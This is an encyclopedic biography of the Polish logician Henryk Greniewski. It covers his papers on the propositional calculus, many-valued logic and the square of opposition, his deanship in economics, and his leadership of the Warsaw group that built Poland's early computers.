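# Henryk Greniewski: Polish logician and pioneer of computing and cybernetics

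## Greniewski's life and posts in Warsaw, 1903–1972

Henryk Greniewski (11 October 1903 – 23 April 1972) was a Polish logician and mathematician who took up computers in middle age, and then cybernetics and its use in economic planning. From 1948 he led the group in Warsaw that set out to build Poland's first computers. He was also a professor and a dean at the University of Warsaw.

His logic papers from around 1950 deal with the propositional calculus, the logic of whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". Polish logicians call such words functors, meaning expressions that form new expressions from others, as "and" forms one statement from two. In the ordinary calculus a statement is either true or false, while a many-valued logic allows more than these two values.

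The computer builders were the Mathematical Apparatus Group (GAM), part of the State Mathematical Institute. The institute opened in Warsaw in 1948 and joined the Polish Academy of Sciences in 1952.

Cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener named in 1948, is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Greniewski's version uses the relatively isolated system, which interacts with its surroundings only through specified inputs and outputs. A farm is a rough example. Its inputs are seed, fertiliser and rain, its output is grain, and the analyst ignores everything else. Seed and fertiliser are controlled inputs because a planner can set them, while rain is an uncontrolled input.

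### Education and the Warsaw school of logic

The dates of birth and death come from EconBiz's *Henryk Greniewski*, an author page in a German search portal for economics. The page takes its personal data from the German National Library, DBpedia and Wikidata, so it is not an independent source. It gives Warsaw as his birthplace, leaves his place of death blank, and lists his occupations as mathematician, computer scientist, logician and university teacher. Its brief German biography describes him as a dean at the University of Warsaw and a professor, but mentions no school, teacher, doctorate or pre-war job. The title of a portrait that Tadeusz Kasprzak published in 1965, "Männer der Wissenschaft: Prof. Dr. Henryk Greniewski" ("Men of Science"), suggests that he had a doctorate by then.

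Greniewski was twelve in 1915, when the German occupiers allowed a Polish university to reopen in Warsaw, his native city. Jan Łukasiewicz, a philosopher from Lvov, came to lecture on logic to philosophers and mathematicians. Within fifteen years Heinrich Scholz, a German historian of logic, was calling Warsaw one of the capitals of the subject. Woleński (1995), in *Mathematical Logic in Poland 1900–1939*, attributes Warsaw's standing largely to the mathematicians. Zygmunt Janiszewski, Wacław Sierpiński and Stefan Mazurkiewicz wanted Polish mathematics to concentrate on set theory and topology, which were then new, and they also made logic and the foundations of mathematics central. Their faculty hired two professors of logic who had not trained as mathematicians, Stanisław Leśniewski and, after his time as a government minister, Łukasiewicz. In Cracow, where logic had been stronger before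 1918, mathematicians treated it as an introduction to their subject and kept it marginal.

The Warsaw school of logic formed around the two professors. Alfred Tarski, Leśniewski's student, became its third leader in the mid-1920s. The propositional calculus was one of the school's main subjects throughout the 1920s, and from 1926 Łukasiewicz ran a seminar where students presented their results on it. He had outlined a three-valued logic in two lectures in Lvov in 1920. The school had only a dozen or so members, but Woleński estimates that nowhere else had a third as many working logicians. By 1939 Poland had five professorships in mathematical logic, two of them in Warsaw. The only one abroad was at Münster.

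Greniewski came from Warsaw and later wrote on the propositional calculus, but the evidence does not establish that he was a pupil of Łukasiewicz or Leśniewski. Woleński's list of the Warsaw logicians omits him, though it includes minor figures such as Jerzy Billig and Jerachmiel Brykman, as well as philosophers and a priest with an interest in logic. Woleński offers the minor names only as examples, so the omission is weak evidence that Greniewski was outside the group. The subject of his later papers is equally weak evidence that he belonged to it. Every student of mathematics in interwar Poland had to take a general course in logic, and even secondary schools taught the propositional calculus, so a Pole of his generation could have learned the basics without studying under either professor.

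His doctorate is harder to trace, because he is missing from a list of interwar doctorates in mathematics and logic at the University of Warsaw. *Doktoraty z matematyki i logiki na Uniwersytecie Warszawskim w okresie międzywojennym* (Oddział Warszawski PTM, 2017), which the Warsaw branch of the Polish Mathematical Society presented at a meeting, lists 43 doctorates from 1918 to 1939, 34 in mathematics and nine in logic. Łukasiewicz supervised five of them and Leśniewski one, Tarski's.

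The university's records have a large gap, so on that ground alone a missing name would mean very little. Piotrowski's *Doktoraty z matematyki i logiki na Uniwersytecie Warszawskim w latach 1915–1939* describes how the building of the Faculty of Mathematics and Natural Sciences burned down in a Soviet air raid on the night of 20 August 1942, with the papers of the commission that had handled doctorates since 1924. Most of the student files survive, but for people who took a Warsaw doctorate without having studied there, all the doctoral papers are lost.

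For the 2017 list, the branch used student files and also the registers of doctorates from the Faculty of Philosophy and from the Faculty of Mathematics and Natural Sciences, which took over its mathematical side in 1927. A doctorate in mathematics or logic from either faculty should appear in those registers regardless of the fire, so Greniewski's absence from the list makes a Warsaw doctorate in those subjects before the war less likely. It has little bearing on a doctorate in some other field, from another university, or from after 1945.

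His absence from the list also does not settle whether he belonged to the school. Woleński counts Mojżesz Presburger as a full member, though Presburger is not on the list either. Presburger proved a famous theorem about the arithmetic of addition, but Tarski judged it insufficient for a doctorate.

### The war and the State Mathematical Institute

Greniewski was 35 when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. EconBiz has no information on his work in the preceding decade or during the occupation. If he had no university post in the 1930s, that would not have been unusual even for a better-known logician, since Tarski taught in secondary schools and Presburger worked as a clerk.

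In the first month of the war, the entire stock of *Collectanea Logica*, a journal Łukasiewicz had just prepared for publication, was destroyed. The Germans banned higher education, but the university's teachers continued teaching in secret. Adolf Lindenbaum, one of the school's most gifted members, died in 1941, and his wife, the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, died in 1942. Mordchaj Wajsberg, who had axiomatized Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic in his thesis, probably also died in 1941. When the university resumed work in 1945, it was short of professors and books.

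The proceedings of the Sixth Congress of Polish Mathematicians, held in Warsaw from 20 to 23 September 1948, include a paper by Greniewski on functors. *Henryk Greniewski. Functors of the propositional calculus* reviews this paper first in a group of his papers, including one he published with the Warsaw Scientific Society. He was 44 by then and active in the mathematicians' congress and learned society, whatever his formal training had been.

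The State Mathematical Institute was founded the same year, and Greniewski became the leader of its GAM. When the Institute passed to the Academy in 1952, it became part of a national organisation that ran its own research institutes separately from the universities. A scholar could hold a research post in one system and a chair in the other. Greniewski's university career is the better documented. EconBiz lists the University of Warsaw as his only affiliation and omits both the Institute and the Academy, so his exact title at the Institute and any rank he may have held in the Academy remain unclear.

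Greniewski's publications from the mid-1950s suggest that he kept working on logic while he took up engineering problems. The page *Henryk Greniewski* in the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists some of them, including a 1955 paper on the use of two-element Boolean algebra in electronic circuits. This algebra is the propositional calculus written with 1 and 0 for true and false, and it suits circuits because a switch is either on or off. He followed this with a paper on the history of Chinese logic in 1956 and one on John Stuart Mill's methods of induction in 1957.

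### Professor and dean in a planned economy

Greniewski spent at least part of his university career in economics. In the foreword to the economics faculty's jubilee book, Leszczyńska's *Księga jubileuszowa Wydziału Nauk Ekonomicznych Uniwersytetu Warszawskiego 1953–2013* (2013), Jan Jakub Michałek, then dean, names him among the eminent professors who had worked at the faculty, along with Oskar Lange, Edward Lipiński, Witold Kula, Czesław Bobrowski, Włodzimierz Brus and Stefan Zaleski. Michałek calls them *autorytety*, "authorities" in the sense of people whose judgement carries weight, which does not imply that they held office. The foreword is therefore good evidence that Greniewski taught at the faculty, but it does not show whether he was ever a dean.

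The economy of the time helps explain a logician's presence in that company. After 1945 Poland's communist government replaced most of the market with central planning. State planners decided what factories should produce and which materials they should receive, and set these targets years ahead, as in the six-year plan that began in 1950. Every target depended on others, since making more steel required more coal, which in turn required more machinery. Planning on this scale took a great deal of calculation.

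It called for little open inquiry at first. Leszczyńska describes how the ruling party took over Warsaw's main business school in 1949 to make it a "Marxist forge" of economists, and how universities adopted a uniform syllabus on the Soviet pattern. At a national congress of science in 1951, Brus, then a young Marxist, dismissed all the achievements of pre-war Polish economics. The authorities gradually pushed non-Marxist economists out of teaching and research. The university had too few rooms for the crowds at compulsory lectures, so lecturers used a cinema.

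*Zarządzenie Ministra Szkolnictwa Wyższego z dnia 7 września 1953 r* (1953), an order from the minister of higher education, created the university's Faculty of Political Economy. Economics had until then belonged to the Faculty of Law. Lipiński became the new faculty's first dean. The staff was small and came mostly from the law faculty, and only Lipiński, Kula and Zaleski had long experience of university teaching.

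The new faculty was meant to train Marxist economists, but within three years its professors were attacking the official doctrine. At a congress in June 1956, during the political thaw that followed Stalin's death, economists complained of dogmatism and stagnation in their field. Lange, who had taught in the United States before and during the war, took over the department of economics in the academic year 1956/57. He also chaired the Economic Council, which advised the government from 1957 and whose leading members wanted to bring market elements into the plan. Foreign economists visited, including Wassily Leontief, known for his tables of how much each industry buys from every other. Lipiński later recalled that people called Warsaw a "Socialist Cambridge".

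Mathematical methods gained ground in the same years. According to the University of Warsaw's *History of the Faculty*, the faculty added a department of econometrics, the statistical measurement of economic relations, in September 1957. Greniewski's background would have suited the department, but the university's account does not mention him, and Michałek's foreword does not say when he arrived. Of the colleagues Michałek names, Lipiński worked at the faculty from 1953 to 1960, Zaleski from 1953 to 1959, Brus from 1954 to 1968, Lange from 1956 to 1965 and Bobrowski from 1956 to 1968. All of these dates fall within the life of the first faculty, so Greniewski's time there very probably did too.

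EconBiz lists Greniewski as a dean at the University of Warsaw but gives no faculty or years. The faculty was probably economics, where Michałek places him. If so, he must have served between Lipiński's term and Bobrowski's resignation. Lipiński was dean when the faculty began in 1953. Bobrowski was dean in March 1968 and resigned when the authorities shut down the faculty's courses. Economics did not become a separate faculty again until 1977, five years after Greniewski's death.

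The government dissolved the Economic Council in 1963, and party officials came to regard the faculty as "revisionist", their word for Marxists who departed from the official line. On 30 March 1968, after that month's student protests, they ended the courses in political economy and stripped the students of their status. The professors they considered revisionists lost their jobs. What remained of the faculty became an institute within a new Faculty of Social Sciences.

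Greniewski was 64 that spring. EconBiz lists no end date for his professorship, so it is unclear whether he was still teaching when the courses ended or moved to the new institute. He died four years later, at 68.

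## His work in formal logic

Between 1948 and 1957, Greniewski wrote nine works on logic in addition to his paper on circuits. Four are short papers on the propositional calculus. The rest are a textbook, a new treatment of the square of opposition, a two-part study of many-valued logic, a paper on causal reasoning and a joint note on Chinese logic. His best claim to originality is his work on the propositional calculus, the square of opposition and many-valued logic, where he built his own formal tools. It is harder to establish how much use other logicians had for those tools.

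### Functors of any number of variables

The truth table for a functor such as "and" or "if … then" has four rows, because the two statements it joins can be true or false in four combinations. There are 16 ways to fill in the four rows, and so 16 functors of this kind. With three statements there are 256, and with four there are 65,536, far too many to examine one at a time.

Greniewski took up these larger functors in his paper for the Warsaw congress of 1948. Greniewski (1949) returned to them in *Certain notions of the theory of numbers as applied to the propositional calculus*, a five-page paper in English that a Czechoslovak journal printed among lectures on logic and set theory. In it he remarked that logicians had hardly studied functions of more than two variables. The only exceptions he knew of were his own congress paper and a work by the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski. He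 wanted methods that would work for any number of variables, and he found what he called "rather unexpected assistance" in elementary number theory.

His main device is a formula that picks one statement from a list. In the simplest case there is one controlling statement, p, and a list of two, q₁ and q₂. The formula reads "(if not p, then q₁) and (if p, then q₂)", so it has the truth value of q₁ when p is false and that of q₂ when p is true. Two controlling statements pick from a list of four, as follows, with 0 for false and 1 for true:

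| p₂ | p₁ | Statement picked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | q₁ |
| 0 | 1 | q₂ |
| 1 | 0 | q₃ |
| 1 | 1 | q₄ |

Each further controlling statement doubles the list. Greniewski defines the longer formulas step by step. In each step, the new statement determines whether the entry comes from the first or second half of the list, and the earlier statements then determine which entry within that half.

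Number theory comes in with the numbering. Read as binary digits, the values of the controlling statements give the position of the chosen entry, counting from zero. Greniewski wrote a formula for those digits using E(x), the whole-number part of x. The m-th digit from the right of the number n − 1 is

E((n − 1)/2ᵐ⁻¹) − 2 · E((n − 1)/2ᵐ).

For the third entry, n is 3 and n − 1 is 2. The first digit is E(2/1) − 2 · E(2/2) = 2 − 2 = 0, and the second is E(2/2) − 2 · E(2/4) = 1 − 0 = 1. The binary number is therefore 10, and the formula picks q₃ when p₂ is true and p₁ is false, as in the table.

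Once the entries are fixed as true or false, any functor is a string of zeros and ones, and Greniewski's theorems are rules for calculating with such strings. Negating a formula means negating every entry in its list, and joining two formulas that have the same controlling statements means joining their lists entry by entry. For example (not one of his), "or" has the list 0111 and "not both" has the list 1110. Joining them with "and" gives 0110, which is "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.

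He also gave a rule for combining formulas with different controlling statements. If one formula has m controlling statements and the other has n, the combined list has 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ entries, one for each pairing of an entry from the first list with one from the second. Two more theorems deal with "some" and "all". Some setting of the controlling statements makes the formula true exactly when at least one entry is true, and every setting makes it true exactly when all entries are true.

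Greniewski stated these results as "schemes", expressions containing a variable for a number, which become ordinary formulas when a numeral replaces the variable. The paper's main gain is that one scheme covers infinitely many theorems. The underlying facts were older. George Boole had split logical functions into cases in much the same way in the nineteenth century, and the American logician Emil Post had shown in 1921 that the propositional calculus can express a truth table of any size. Greniewski included no proofs and did not apply his method to any open problem. He had already done part of the work in the 1948 paper, to which he refers readers for comparable propositions and for his way of bringing "some" and "all" into the calculus.

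### Groups, fields and arithmetic in truth values

The two remaining papers on the propositional calculus have more ambitious subjects. One is on groups and fields definable in the calculus, and the other is *Arithmetics of natural numbers as part of the bi-valued propositional calculus* (Greniewski, 1951). Both came out in 1952, in volumes for earlier years, according to the publication details in *Henryk Greniewski. Functors of the propositional calculus*.

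A group is a set with one operation, such as addition, that one can always undo. A field has addition and multiplication, and allows subtraction as well as division by anything except zero. The fractions form a field.

The truth values false (0) and true (1) can form the smallest field, which has only two elements. If "exclusive or" serves as addition and "and" as multiplication, then 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, while 1 × 1 = 1 and every other product is 0. These are the rules for adding and multiplying odd and even numbers, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. This example does not come from Greniewski's papers, although his 1949 paper defines "exclusive or" under the name "symmetrical difference".

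Pairs of truth values can represent the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 00, 01, 10 and 11. In arithmetic modulo 4, counting starts again at 0 after 3, as on a clock with four hours. To add two pairs:

- The right-hand digit of the sum is the "exclusive or" of the two right-hand digits.
- The carry is 1 if both right-hand digits are 1, so it is their "and".
- The left-hand digit of the sum is the "exclusive or" of the two left-hand digits and the carry.

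In binary, 3 + 2 is 11 + 10. The right-hand digits give 1 with no carry and the left-hand digits cancel, which leaves 01, so 3 + 2 = 1. For 3 + 3, the right-hand digits cancel but produce a carry, and the answer is 10, or 2.

The four pairs form a group under this addition, but they do not form a field with multiplication modulo 4, because 2 × 2 = 0 and so 2 has no reciprocal. A field with four elements exists, but it has a different multiplication table and its addition ignores the carry, so 3 + 3 = 0.

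The calculus can express every truth table, so it can express the operations of any finite group or field whose elements are coded as strings of truth values. A logician in 1950 would not have been surprised that such definitions exist. Anything new would have to be in their form, such as a single scheme that covered groups of many sizes.

Arithmetic is a harder case, because there are infinitely many counting numbers. Truth tables can determine whether any formula of the propositional calculus is a theorem, but logicians had known since the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide every statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers. The ordinary calculus therefore cannot contain all of arithmetic. Greniewski must have either dealt with only part of arithmetic or added something to the calculus, as he did with his schemes in 1949.

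The *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, the main American journal in the field, did not review the four papers until 1968, at least sixteen years after they were published, and then covered them together in two pages. The journal tried to review everything published on symbolic logic, so a review there was not a mark of distinction. Language alone does not explain the long delay, since all four papers had English titles and at least one was in English. There is no documented case of a later logician using the papers' results.

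### The square of opposition

Greniewski's revision of the square of opposition found a reader abroad. The square is a diagram with a type of sentence at each corner: "All S are P", "No S is P", "Some S is P" and "Some S is not P". Diagonally opposite sentences contradict each other, so exactly one of "All S are P" and "Some S is not P" is true. The "all" and "no" sentences cannot both be true, and the two "some" sentences cannot both be false. "All S are P" implies "Some S is P", and "No S is P" implies "Some S is not P".

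In modern logic, the step from "all" to "some" fails when there are no S. "All unicorns are white" counts as true, since no unicorn is an exception, but "Some unicorn is white" counts as false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) describes an older solution, which most logicians took for granted for centuries. They counted "Some unicorn is not white" as true if there are no unicorns. "All unicorns are white" and "Some unicorn is white" are then both false, and "No unicorn is white" is true, so every relation in the square holds.

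Greniewski's paper, whose Polish title means "An attempt to 'rejuvenate' the logical square", appeared in 1953 in the first volume of the Polish journal *Studia Logica*, followed by a complete Russian translation. Rybaříková (2016) explains in *Prior on Aristotle's logical squares* that he introduced a new operator, written as a box, to make the square more precise, and calls this a unique attempt to formalize the square.

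Arthur Prior, a New Zealand logician who became known for his logic of time, discussed Greniewski's operator in "Aristotle on Logical Squares", an unpublished paper now in the Bodleian Library in Oxford. The catalogue *Life and Work of Arthur Norman Prior* includes Per Hasle's notes on the folder that holds the paper.

Prior seems to have come to Greniewski's work through a review by Bendiek, which Rybaříková treats as an important link between the two papers. The review is probably the one published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as *Henryk Greniewski. Próba “odmlodzenia” kwadratu logicznego* (1955), with the titles translated into German. Prior tried to connect the operator with Aristotle's own definitions. Rybaříková judges that the attempt failed, perhaps because Greniewski meant to modernise the square rather than interpret Aristotle. Prior's interest is good evidence that the operator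 deserved a first-rate logician's attention, but because he left the paper in a folder, it is poor evidence of influence.

### Truth values and the future

Greniewski published his study of many-valued logic in two parts in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* in 1957. At about sixty pages, it is far longer than any of his other papers on logic. It addresses a question Aristotle asked, whether a statement about tomorrow's sea battle is already true or false today. Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic gave such statements the third value.

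According to Godycki-Cwirko (1988), in *Rozważania wokół wartości logicznych*, a Polish article on truth values, Greniewski first split the principle of bivalence into two claims, that every sentence is true or false and that no true sentence is false. He then went beyond the principle to allow for sentences that nobody can judge true or false now but that people will be able to judge at a definite later time. For this he divided time into separate segments. He grouped the conjunctions and disjunctions of sentences describing a situation at a given moment into equivalence classes, and gave different classes different values.

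A logic that refers to segments of time seems to have one advantage over a logic with a single third value, because it can distinguish undecided statements that will be settled at different times. Suppose that on Monday nobody can yet say whether a ship will sail on Tuesday or whether it will arrive on Friday. Łukasiewicz's system gives both statements the same middle value, although the first will be settled three days before the second.

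It is less clear whether Greniewski thought that such statements lack a truth value or only that people do not know it yet. Godycki-Cwirko's wording, about what "we" can assign at a given moment, fits the second view. He also considers Greniewski's position close to that of the Polish logician Roman Suszko, who argued in the same year that logic takes the division into true and false from everyday language and can add further divisions. On that reading, Greniewski's extra values would add to truth and falsity without replacing them.

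Godycki-Cwirko names Greniewski alongside Łukasiewicz, Dmitri Bochvar and Stephen Kleene among those who took logic beyond two values. No later logician is known to have listed him with more eminent figures, although the list is illustrative and the others had all published their systems earlier. Godycki-Cwirko also builds his own logic by starting with true and false, adding a connective that turns them into two new values, and repeating the step. He notes that the result is similar in some ways to Greniewski's construction.

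Indexes give the paper's title as "2n+1 logical values", and so does the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in *Henryk Greniewski. 2n+1 wartości logicznych* (1964). But repeated doubling produces powers of two, so the printed title may have lost a raised exponent.

### The textbook and the papers on Mill and Chinese logic

*Elementy logiki formalnej* ("Elements of Formal Logic") is by far Greniewski's longest work on the subject, at 492 pages. The state scientific publishing house published it in Warsaw in 1955, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* reviewed it the next year in *Henryk Greniewski. Elementy logiki formalnej* (1956). Its length and publisher suggest a full course of study, but there are no figures for how many students used it or where.

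In 1957 Greniewski turned to the work of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, who had described five methods for finding causes by experiment. According to the encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction*, Mill held that these methods serve both to discover causal relationships and to prove them. Greniewski chose the method of concomitant variations, in which the investigator looks for two things that change together. For example, if a metal rod grows longer whenever its temperature rises, heat and length are probably causally connected. The method suits influences that an experimenter can vary but never remove, such as the rod's temperature.

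Greniewski was joining a Polish discussion that had begun a decade earlier. In *Podstawy analizy metodologicznej kanonów Milla*, Łoś (1947) had built two formal systems for analysing Mill's methods, and expected them to yield exact definitions of other concepts in the empirical sciences. Greniewski's paper drew a short discussion in the same volume of *Studia Logica*. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* lists this discussion in *Henryk Greniewski. Milla kanon zmian towarzysza̧cych* (1958). Zbigniew Czerwiński published another study of Mill's methods in *Studia Logica* in 1960, but it is unknown whether he drew on Greniewski.

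Greniewski and Wojtasiewicz (1956) presented their three-page note, *From the history of chinese logic*, as a preliminary part of a more comprehensive joint paper. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* did not review it until 1972, the year Greniewski died. That year the journal also reviewed *Janusz Chmielewski. Notes on early Chinese logic* (1972), a series of four articles from the 1960s totalling more than seventy pages.

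## The group that set out to build Poland's first computers, 1948–1956

Greniewski wrote many of his logic papers while running the Mathematical Apparatus Group. He has a fair claim to be a founder of Polish computing, because he led the group from its first day and directed its early theoretical work. But other people had the idea of building a computer, and his engineers built the machines.

### The seminar of 23 December 1948

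The group began at a small seminar in the Experimental Physics building on Hoża Street in Warsaw. Hołyński's history of Polish computing, *Polska informatyka* (2019), lists six participants: the topologist Kazimierz Kuratowski, the logicians Greniewski and Andrzej Mostowski, and the young engineers Krystyn Bochenek, Leon Łukaszewicz and Romuald Marczyński. Kuratowski, the director of the new State Mathematical Institute, had called the meeting. He had just returned from the United States, impressed by the electronic calculating machines there, and thought Poland should build at least one. The participants agreed to set up GAM within the Institute, with Greniewski as its head.

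Their model was ENIAC, an American military computer with more than 18,000 valves, the glass tubes used before transistors. Hołyński doubts that Kuratowski ever saw it, since the Americans had little reason to show it to a visitor from communist Poland. In his memoirs, Kuratowski mentions only an IBM machine, probably the one that passers-by could watch through a window on Madison Avenue in New York.

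Kuratowski had been planning for at least a year. In a letter to the rector of the University of Warsaw, he proposed to study the American machines on his trip and to send several young mathematicians to train at Princeton or a similar place. He made the trip, but the mathematicians never went. The army may have been interested too. Janusz Groszkowski, who directed the State Telecommunications Institute, recalled in 1973 that he and other professors advising the defence minister had pressed for work on computers, and that GAM was the result. Greniewski does not appear in either account as an originator of the plan.

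Greniewski does not seem to have picked the engineers either. Łukaszewicz, who worked at Groszkowski's institute, went to see Kuratowski in November 1948 and learned that Kuratowski already had Greniewski in mind as head but had no other candidates. Łukaszewicz suggested Bochenek and Marczyński, whom he knew from the technical university in Gdańsk. *Początki informatyki w Polsce* (Madey and Sysło, 2000) describes all three as graduates of Warsaw's technical university, but Łukaszewicz's own recollection is better evidence.

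It is unclear why Kuratowski chose Greniewski. Greniewski's paper for the mathematicians' congress that September was about functors, which are close to the theory of switching circuits. In his 1988 memoir, Łukaszewicz also remembered Greniewski as a statistician, and statisticians knew how much labour long calculations took. Łukaszewicz called him "Dr" Greniewski. If that title is right, Greniewski had his doctorate by the end of 1948.

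### Defining a computing machine

Much of Warsaw was still in ruins, and for the first year and a half the group had no premises. Its members planned laboratory work, read what foreign literature they could get and held seminars. *50 lat polskich komputerów* (Nowakowski 2008) quotes Łukaszewicz, who recalled that they discussed, among other things, how to define a computing machine correctly. Greniewski led these discussions, "of course, as a logician". Łukaszewicz later regarded the topic as part of the mathematical foundations of computer science.

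It was hard to define what the calculating machines of the 1940s had in common, because they contained wheels, relays or valves, and some represented numbers by digits while others used voltages. Alan Turing had published a definition in 1936 for machines that work in separate steps, but it is unknown whether the Warsaw group used it or what definition the group reached. The seminar is good evidence that Greniewski brought logic into Polish computing at the start, but not that he added to the theory.

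Madey and Sysło also credit him with directing the conceptual work on a programmable digital machine made of relays. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes, so the current in one circuit can control another. A programmable machine follows a list of instructions that its user can change.

In 1950 Zdzisław Pawlak, another member of the group, built a machine called GAM-1, which nobody used for real calculations. Programista (2025), a Polish magazine for programmers, describes it as an electromechanical training exercise that the group built because it had money left over. The machine handled two-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 3, and performed one operation a second. It had eight memory cells and read its instructions from paper tape.

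Adding 2 and 1 on GAM-1 took four instructions:

1. Put 2 in the first register, a place for holding a number.
2. Put 1 in the second register.
3. Add the two.
4. Send the result to a pair of lamps, which both light up to show 3 (binary 11).

GAM-1 may have grown out of Greniewski's relay project. It was digital and programmable, the date fits, and electromechanical machines of the time normally used relays, but neither Madey and Sysło nor Programista connects the two. Nowakowski writes that work on building computers began in 1952 and treats a memory unit from 1953 as the first finished device, so he evidently did not count GAM-1. The machine does seem to have existed, since Programista prints a photograph of it from a 1960 book by Adam Empacher, one of the group's mathematicians. The group dismantled it in 1955.

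### Boolean algebra and electronic circuits

Greniewski's most substantial surviving work with his engineers is *Application of bi-elemental Boolean algebra to electronic circuits*, which he wrote with Bochenek and Marczyński. *Studia Logica* published it in English in 1955, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* reviewed it a year later. At 70 pages, it is longer than any of his papers on pure logic. His name comes first, out of alphabetical order, probably because he did most of the work or was the senior author.

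A simple circuit, which is an illustration and not an example from the paper, shows how a logical formula can describe switching. Suppose a lamp should light when switch p is closed together with either q or r. Let each letter be true when its switch is closed. Two switches one after the other on the same wire work like "and", because current flows only if both are closed. Two switches on parallel wires work like "or", because current can take either path. The most direct design has two parallel branches, one with p and q and the other with p and r:

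(p and q) or (p and r).

This needs four contacts, since p appears in both branches. In the propositional calculus the formula is equivalent to

p and (q or r).

The second formula describes a circuit with p on the main wire, followed by q and r on parallel branches. It lights the lamp in the same cases but needs only three contacts. In an electronic circuit, high and low voltages can take the place of closed and open switches, and a shorter formula can save valves, which mattered to the group because its valves kept failing.

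The American engineer Claude Shannon (1938) had applied such an algebra to relay circuits and looked for the circuits with the fewest contacts. *Boolean algebra in electronic circuit design* (Washburn 1954), a paper from Bell Telephone Laboratories, extended the approach from relays to electronic switching. The Warsaw paper of 1955 was still fairly early, because engineers had been slow to adopt the algebra. Bullynck (2019) explains in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean* that it helped in only a few situations, and that engineers had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how. Greniewski's co-authors had that know-how. Marczyński in particular had been designing a digital computer since 1953, so the paper probably drew on practical experience, although it is unclear whether any of the group's machines were based on it.

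### Three rooms and three machines

In the autumn of 1950 the group finally received three rooms in a rebuilt house at 8 Śniadeckich Street, which had belonged to the Warsaw Scientific Society. The group used one room for meetings and another for storing parts. The largest became a laboratory, where Bochenek, Łukaszewicz and Marczyński each led work on a different machine. Polish valves were not good enough, so they used ones the German army had left behind, and they built many of their own measuring instruments.

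Bochenek and Łukaszewicz chose analogue machines, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Bochenek's ARAL solved systems of algebraic equations by successive approximation. Łukaszewicz's ARR solved differential equations, which describe how quantities change. It had about 400 valves and could handle up to eight equations at once. Users changed the equations' parameters by turning knobs and saw the effect immediately on several screens. According to Hołyński, the ARR was the first computing machine in Poland to go into regular use, and engineers used it for six years on problems such as turbine and aircraft design.

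Historians disagree about when the ARR was finished. Hołyński and Nowakowski give 1953, while Madey and Sysło give 1955, as does Programista. The two sources for 1953 may not be independent, because Hołyński cites Nowakowski's essay and describes the machine in very similar words. The ARR's builders won a state prize in 1955, which could explain the later date if someone confused the award with the machine's completion. An earlier finish would also have left time to demonstrate the machine's worth before the award. The evidence slightly favours 1953, but the ARR may equally have worked in the laboratory that year and entered service later.

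Marczyński took on the harder task, a digital computer that could run any program. He first needed a memory, which he and Henryk Furman completed in 1953. It stored digits as pulses of sound travelling through steel tubes filled with mercury. Sound moves through mercury much more slowly than a signal moves through a wire, so a tube could hold a series of pulses. Electronics at the far end sent them back to the start. The tubes had to be perfectly straight, so the group used gun barrels from a factory in Radom.

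The EMAL computer had about 1,000 valves and could store 512 numbers of about 40 bits each. Marczyński worked on it from 1953 to 1955 but never got the whole machine running. Sections he had painstakingly started up would fail after two or three days. The team worked mostly at night, when the power supply was steadier and the trams had stopped. Colleagues joked that "EMAL liczy niemal", roughly "EMAL almost computes". Madey and Sysło say that its logic followed the American EDVAC, while Programista says it followed the British EDSAC. Both may be partly right, since the EDSAC's designers had followed the plans for the EDVAC.

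How much Greniewski contributed to these three designs is unclear. His best claim to some credit is that he headed the group in which their builders learned the work. Kuratowski later considered training a sizeable body of specialists more important than the first machines. He credited the successes to the young designers' ability and to the organisational effort of the whole Institute, which included Greniewski's leadership.

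### The change of leadership and the XYZ

By early 1956 Greniewski was no longer in charge of building computers. The Institute put everyone into a single team to try again to build a digital machine. Hołyński writes that Marczyński led it first, but that Łukaszewicz soon replaced him because the EMAL still did not work and the ARR did. Nowakowski mentions only Łukaszewicz, but Madey and Sysło list Marczyński and then Łukaszewicz as heads, which supports Hołyński's version.

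Sources disagree on when the group changed its name, which makes it harder to date the end of Greniewski's leadership. Madey and Sysło write that GAM became the Department of Mathematical Apparatus (ZAM) in 1956. Hołyński writes that the name changed in December 1953 and that the department separated from the Institute in 1956. If Hołyński is right, Greniewski could have given up the post at either reorganisation or between them. The paper on circuits shows only that he had worked with Bochenek and Marczyński before it came out in 1955. He therefore led the group for at most seven years or a little more, and possibly only five.

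The reason for his departure is also unclear, but it was probably practical. The team now had one large engineering job and needed someone who had made complicated electronics work. Kuratowski said the department separated from the Institute because its staff and budget had outgrown those of the other departments. Greniewski may also have wanted to leave, since he published on Chinese logic and on Mill in the next two years. Nothing in these accounts suggests a quarrel.

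Łukaszewicz's team got the XYZ running in the autumn of 1958. It had 400 valves and 2,000 diodes and performed about 800 operations a second. The designers simplified the layout of the American IBM 701 and reused the type of mercury memory that Marczyński had developed for the EMAL. Bogdan Miś, who saw the XYZ as a student, recalled that it ran for an average of 50 minutes between failures. An improved version, the ZAM-2, went into production in 1961, and the department's factory built twelve.

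Hołyński calls the XYZ Poland's first working digital computer, as do Madey and Sysło. Programista gives that title to the PAR(K), a calculating machine for systems of linear equations that Warsaw's technical university completed in 1955, or in 1956 according to Madey and Sysło. Greniewski did not lead either project, but the XYZ's memory and several of its builders came from the group he had led.

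### Marek Greniewski

In 1956, just as Henryk's leadership ended, Marek Greniewski entered the field as head of a new computing unit at the Institute of Nuclear Research. The unit paid for the EMAL 2, which Marczyński built in 1957–1958. The EMAL 2 performed about 150 operations a second, much slower than the XYZ, but it once ran for three months without a break. Mieczysław Warmus took over the unit in 1959, and it developed into the Academy's Computing Centre, which opened in 1961.

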